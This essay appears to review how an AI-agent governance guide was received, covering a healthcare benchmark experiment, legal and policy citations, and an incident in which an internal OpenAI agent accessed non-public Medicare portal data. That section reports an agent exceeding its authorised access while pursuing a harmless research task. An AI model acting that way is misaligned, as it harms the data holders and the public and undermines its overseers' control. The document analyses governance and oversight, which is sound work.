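The guide stresses how unprepared society is for agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that law-following AI may be among the most neglected and urgent topics in law. Partnership on AI, by contrast, thought policymakers had time to prepare, partly because reliability and security problems were holding back the adoption of agents. That view was reasonable in 2025, but it is harder to defend now that agents can finish some tasks that take a person a working week.

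In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) show what gathering evidence on a single measure involves. They wrote an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters that tells an agent how to plan, check its work and recognise decisions it shouldn't make alone. They then put it at the start of the agent's instructions and changed nothing else.

The agents worked on CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare tasks involving 20 apps, 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Twenty-five of the tasks concern prior authorization, in which a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment. The table shows the share of these that each model completed.

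| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 24% | 16% |

Weaker models got no reliable benefit. The average score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, went from 0.330 to 0.333 across all three kinds of task. A smaller Qwen model's average fell from 0.431 to 0.393 on two of them. A single sentence telling Qwen to confirm that its changes had been saved worked better than the whole procedure. It raised the average to 0.590 and the number of completed tasks from two to four out of 20, though with so few tasks this could easily be chance.

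Johnson and Naimi hypothesize that a long procedure competes with the task for a model's attention, so it helps only when the model has reasoning capacity to spare. Even if they are right, spare capacity isn't enough, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol are strong models and gained nothing. The procedure also hurt Gemini badly on the insurer's side of the work, lowering its average score by 0.248.

Guidance specific to each case did better. Opus 4.8 completed 68% of the prior-authorization tasks when it was given a description of what a finished job should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. It completed 48% when the researchers removed the case-specific facts but kept the general advice. They had refined those facts by studying failures on the same 25 tasks, so the higher figure may not hold on new ones.

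The experiment doesn't test the guide's measures. It left out human approvals, enforced limits on what an agent can do and a permanent record of its actions, and it measured whether agents finished their work rather than whether they caused harm. Written instructions are also the kind of control that IMDA trusts least. Removing an agent's access to a bank account should work no matter how little spare capacity the agent has.

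Still, the results support part of Partnership on AI's case. A sensible-looking procedure did nothing for some models and harmed others, which would have been hard to predict without a test. The results are also a reason not to wait for a final answer, because the effect varied so much between models and tasks that regulators would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of models.

### What the Medicare breach adds

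Some evidence comes from accidents, if the people who know about them disclose them. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

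The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

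The email came 83 days after the breach. A rule requiring companies to report incidents soon after discovering them could have cut that delay by about four weeks, or somewhat more if OpenAI found the breach before 12 August. It would have done little about the earlier weeks, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Shortening that earlier period requires better monitoring of agents while they run, which Chan and colleagues had discussed in 2024.

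The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for the unauthorised access and for how it responded. The government plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. These include having officials consider reporting deadlines but don't create any, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

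A legal duty wouldn't guarantee prompt reports either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency's notifications under Australia's data breach scheme. The agency reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them.

The breach is also relevant to who should be responsible. OpenAI had both trained and run the agent, so no separate deployer could have caught the mistake. The agent's assignment was harmless, and the problem was how the agent carried it out, which is the sort of behaviour that law-following AI should prevent. Whether anyone committed a crime is less clear. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked if OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. One of the recommendations is to create an offence of failing to prevent harm by an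 AI model. Liability would then depend on whether the company took reasonable steps, so there would be no need to decide what the agent intended.

One incident isn't enough to establish how common such breaches are, especially since OpenAI found and reported this one itself. It also doesn't show that a reporting law would have prevented the breach. But governments can't learn from incidents they never hear about, so a duty to report would help both those who want evidence before rules and those who want rules now.

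## Who cited the guide, and for what

A United Nations agency repeated the guide's account of how young the field is. An American law firm summarised the guide's five categories, and a group of Australian researchers recommended it as reading on single agents. No government or company is known to have adopted a measure because of the guide.

### The ITU's account of a young field

The ITU describes agent governance as "in its infancy". It notes that very few people are researching interventions, even as spending on building agents grows, and warns that governments and industry are poorly prepared for what could soon be billions of agents. In its summary of the guide, IAPS had already written that interventions were "in their infancy", that only a few researchers were working on them, and that society was largely unprepared for millions or billions of agents.

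The ITU puts "in its infancy" in quotation marks but gives no source. The guide is the likely source. The phrase is too common to prove much by itself, but the other points match too, and the next paragraph cites the guide in a footnote.

The ITU attaches that footnote to a different argument. It explains that legal scholars are adapting the law on human agents to AI, and that bonuses, monitoring and sanctions assume that actions are understandable and decisions are made at a human pace. This argument is much closer to Kolt's than to the guide's, although the guide does raise questions of loyalty and authority. The law firm Baker Botts listed the same problems and failing remedies in its later summary of Kolt's article. The ITU then presents inclusivity, visibility and liability as three pillars of agent governance, which are also Kolt's principles. Kolt's article has no footnote on that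 page, although Kolt is named there as a co-author of *Visibility into AI Agents*.

The guide would have been a better source for a sentence slightly further down. The ITU writes that courts struggle with foreseeability and deterrence when an agent acts against its designer's intent. The guide discusses both problems in its case for new liability rules, but the ITU cites *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues. Whoever prepared the footnotes may have misplaced some.

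On the next page, the ITU argues that infrastructure for agents can make good conduct the default, so that governance depends less on punishing bad outcomes. It cites the guide in a "see also" footnote, which is reasonable because the guide covers agent infrastructure.

The ITU's main citation for that infrastructure is wrong, or at least incomplete. It credits Chan and colleagues' 2024 visibility paper with three functions (attribution, shaping interactions and remedying harm) that come from the 2025 infrastructure paper. Most of the ITU's examples of those functions, including agent cards, real-time monitors and logs, do come from the 2024 paper.

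Mixing the two papers changes the scheme. The infrastructure paper treats rollbacks as a response to harm, but the ITU groups them with monitors and permissions as ways to shape interactions. The ITU's only example of remedying harm is a log, which can help a court decide who was responsible but can't undo anything.

The ITU also connects two subjects that the guide puts in separate categories by suggesting reduced liability or fines for companies that meet standards on identifiers, monitoring and logs. It says cybersecurity and health data law offer precedents. A company would then have a financial reason to keep records that might otherwise mainly help people sue it. But a company could keep perfect records of a badly designed agent, and anyone the agent harmed would still need compensation.

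The ITU also wants workers, civil-society groups and governments in the Global South to help decide what the logs contain and who may consult them. The guide's societal integration category includes schemes to give people broad access to agents, but using an agent does not in itself give people a say in how others govern it.

### A law firm's version of the five categories

Baker Botts' *AI Governance in the Agent Era* is a short blog post from May 2025, the month after the guide came out. It gives each of the guide's five categories a paragraph with examples. Under alignment, it mentions adjusting an agent's tolerance for risk and rewording its written reasoning. Its security examples include sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). Under societal integration, it mentions smart contracts that would let agents enforce agreements with each other.

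Under the guide, developers would do most of the alignment and deployers would build most of the controls. In its summary, Baker Botts instead gives nearly every duty to principals, who are often just the agents' users. The firm tells them to develop tools for shutting agents down and reversing their actions, and suggests publishing detailed reports on the rewards used in training. The advice makes more sense for a company that builds its own agents, since a café owner who subscribes to a purchasing agent can't do any of that.

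Baker Botts's account of liability also differs from the guide's. According to Baker Botts, the researchers suggest giving agents "internal liability regimes" that mirror the law. In the guide's story about AdGent, the advertising agent, the liability process is outside the agent and requires the developer to compensate the financial firm. A rule inside the agent might prevent some harm, but it wouldn't provide compensation.

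The post concludes that the framework represents "many of the current best practices" and that any company developing or deploying agents should consider it. But the guide describes most of the measures as largely untested. A company lawyer who read only the post could easily think the measures had a track record.

In a July 2025 newsletter, Baker Botts advised companies to govern riskier agents more strictly, particularly in sensitive or regulated work. Its further reading list included a piece with the same title as the guide.

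The firm's later note on agents, apparently from January 2026, doesn't mention the guide. In it, Baker Botts starts from Kolt's article and a draft cybersecurity profile from NIST, the US standards agency. It then offers a framework of its own, built around five questions:

- What can the agent do?
- Who is the agent?
- What is it doing?
- Can you stop it?
- Who owns the outcome?

The recommended controls include documented limits on authority, short-lived login credentials, audit logs, kill switches and clear responsibility within the company. Most would fit under the guide's control and visibility categories. There is no separate question about alignment, perhaps because a company that buys an agent has little influence over how the developer trained it.

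By then, the firm also had more law to explain. A California statute in effect since 1 January 2026 prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A federal court had given preliminary approval for job applicants to sue collectively for age discrimination over an AI hiring platform. Clients facing such claims need to know what they could be liable for, which a taxonomy of possible measures doesn't cover.

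### A recommendation in Australia

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the guide its clearest endorsement, including it in a short list of "reputable guidance" for organisations that govern agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

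The other three entries on the list are a framework from Singapore's IMDA, a document on adopting agents carefully from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and a list of the top ten risks of agentic applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The guide is the oldest of the four and the only one from a think tank.

The recommendation is one line long, with no explanation of what an organisation should use the guide for. It also isn't government policy. The department paid for the report, but according to a disclaimer, publishing it doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

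Reid and colleagues list the guide under single-agent guidance, although it also discusses how agents can collude, clash and infect each other. Their own report deals with interactions in much more depth. It divides deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents share:

- **Singular governance:** One organisation governs every agent, as in an internal system for processing claims.
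- **Federated governance:** Several organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- **Open environments:** Agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

A company has fewer options at each successive tier. It can shut down every agent in its own claims system. In a marketplace, it can shut down its own agents but must rely on the marketplace's rules to deal with anyone else's. On the open internet, it may not know who runs the other agent.

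The guide's five categories don't show this difference. A shutdown mechanism counts as a control measure whether or not the organisation worried about an agent has any power over it. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and note where nobody can. The guide rarely covers responsibility in this much detail.

Still, guidance on single agents covers most of what companies were using in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. Most agents were either internal assistants with output that staff or software could check, or customer-facing systems with narrow jobs and strict limits. For companies with such agents, IMDA's framework is probably the better place to start because it gives practical advice on permissions and human review.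 The guide is more useful for finding other measures people have proposed.

### Papers that don't cite it

Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews academic work on the subject published from 2020 to 2025. Their first search returned more than 3,000 papers. They removed duplicates, general work on AI, studies of physical machines such as drones, and papers on other types of AI. That left 54 publications, and they dropped the 33 that had not been peer reviewed. The remaining 21 include *Visibility into AI Agents* and the articles by Kolt and by O'Keefe and colleagues.

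The peer-review rule would have kept the guide out of the final 21, but it doesn't explain why the guide is missing from the reference list, which includes OpenAI's white paper and a report from The Future Society, the organisation Fayyaz worked with on a master's thesis. Raji and Bashir also write that they know of no earlier literature review on governing agentic AI. The guide surveyed much of the same field more than a year earlier, though it isn't a systematic review like theirs.

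Their results do support the guide's view that the field was young. They found only 54 publications from a six-year period that met their criteria other than peer review, and they conclude that governance of agentic AI is still at an early stage.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating what an agent's users can see and do on screen. They examined 22 systems, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code, and identified six design patterns that regulators could require.

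Some of these would make it easier to follow or interrupt an agent. For example, an agent could show its plans and actions step by step and let the user take over at any point. Users could also set rules for when the agent needs approval, and inspect and correct what it remembers about them. In "watch mode", the user must supervise the agent directly while it handles sensitive information, such as on a banking site, and the agent collects less data. The authors warn that a user who is supposed to be watching may stop paying attention, like the driver of a partly automated car.

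In the sixth pattern, the screen would show that the agent is running in a sandbox and whether there is any sign that its activity has leaked out. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the features companies have the least incentive to provide. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because this makes the product easier to use, but few report on the condition of the sandbox.

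These proposals help answer a question the guide leaves open, which is what a user should see before approving an action. Feng and colleagues link their patterns to earlier work by Shavit, Chan, Kolt and others, but don't cite the guide. This is understandable, since someone building on agent IDs needs the paper that explains how they would work, and the guide mostly summarizes other people's ideas. But two papers are too few to show how researchers in general treat the guide.

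### No known adoption or sustained critique

Baker Botts came closest to getting the guide's measures adopted, by telling companies to consider the whole framework. A client may have followed this advice without outsiders knowing, because companies rarely publish what they read before writing internal rules.

It would take a citation, or an account from someone involved in the decision, to show that the guide influenced a rule, since similarity alone isn't enough. IMDA, for example, recommends giving agents unique identities and restricting their tools, but OpenAI had suggested both in 2023.

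There is no known sustained critique of the guide either, though this doesn't mean that everyone agrees with it. The guide doesn't rank the measures, so it makes few claims that a critic could test. Critics can more easily argue with the individual proposals, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* does with law-following AI.

### Who gets the credit

Both of the ITU's footnotes to the guide name only Kraprayoon and leave out his co-authors, Williams and Fayyaz. The ITU names all twelve authors when it cites *Visibility into AI Agents*, so it wasn't shortening its references to save space. More likely, it copied the author from the IAPS website, which shows only Kraprayoon's name beside the guide.

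Baker Botts credits "a team of researchers" from IAPS without naming them. Reid and colleagues name all three authors in an endnote, the only one of these citations to mention Fayyaz. The endnote cites the guide as a whole, so it doesn't show what Fayyaz contributed.
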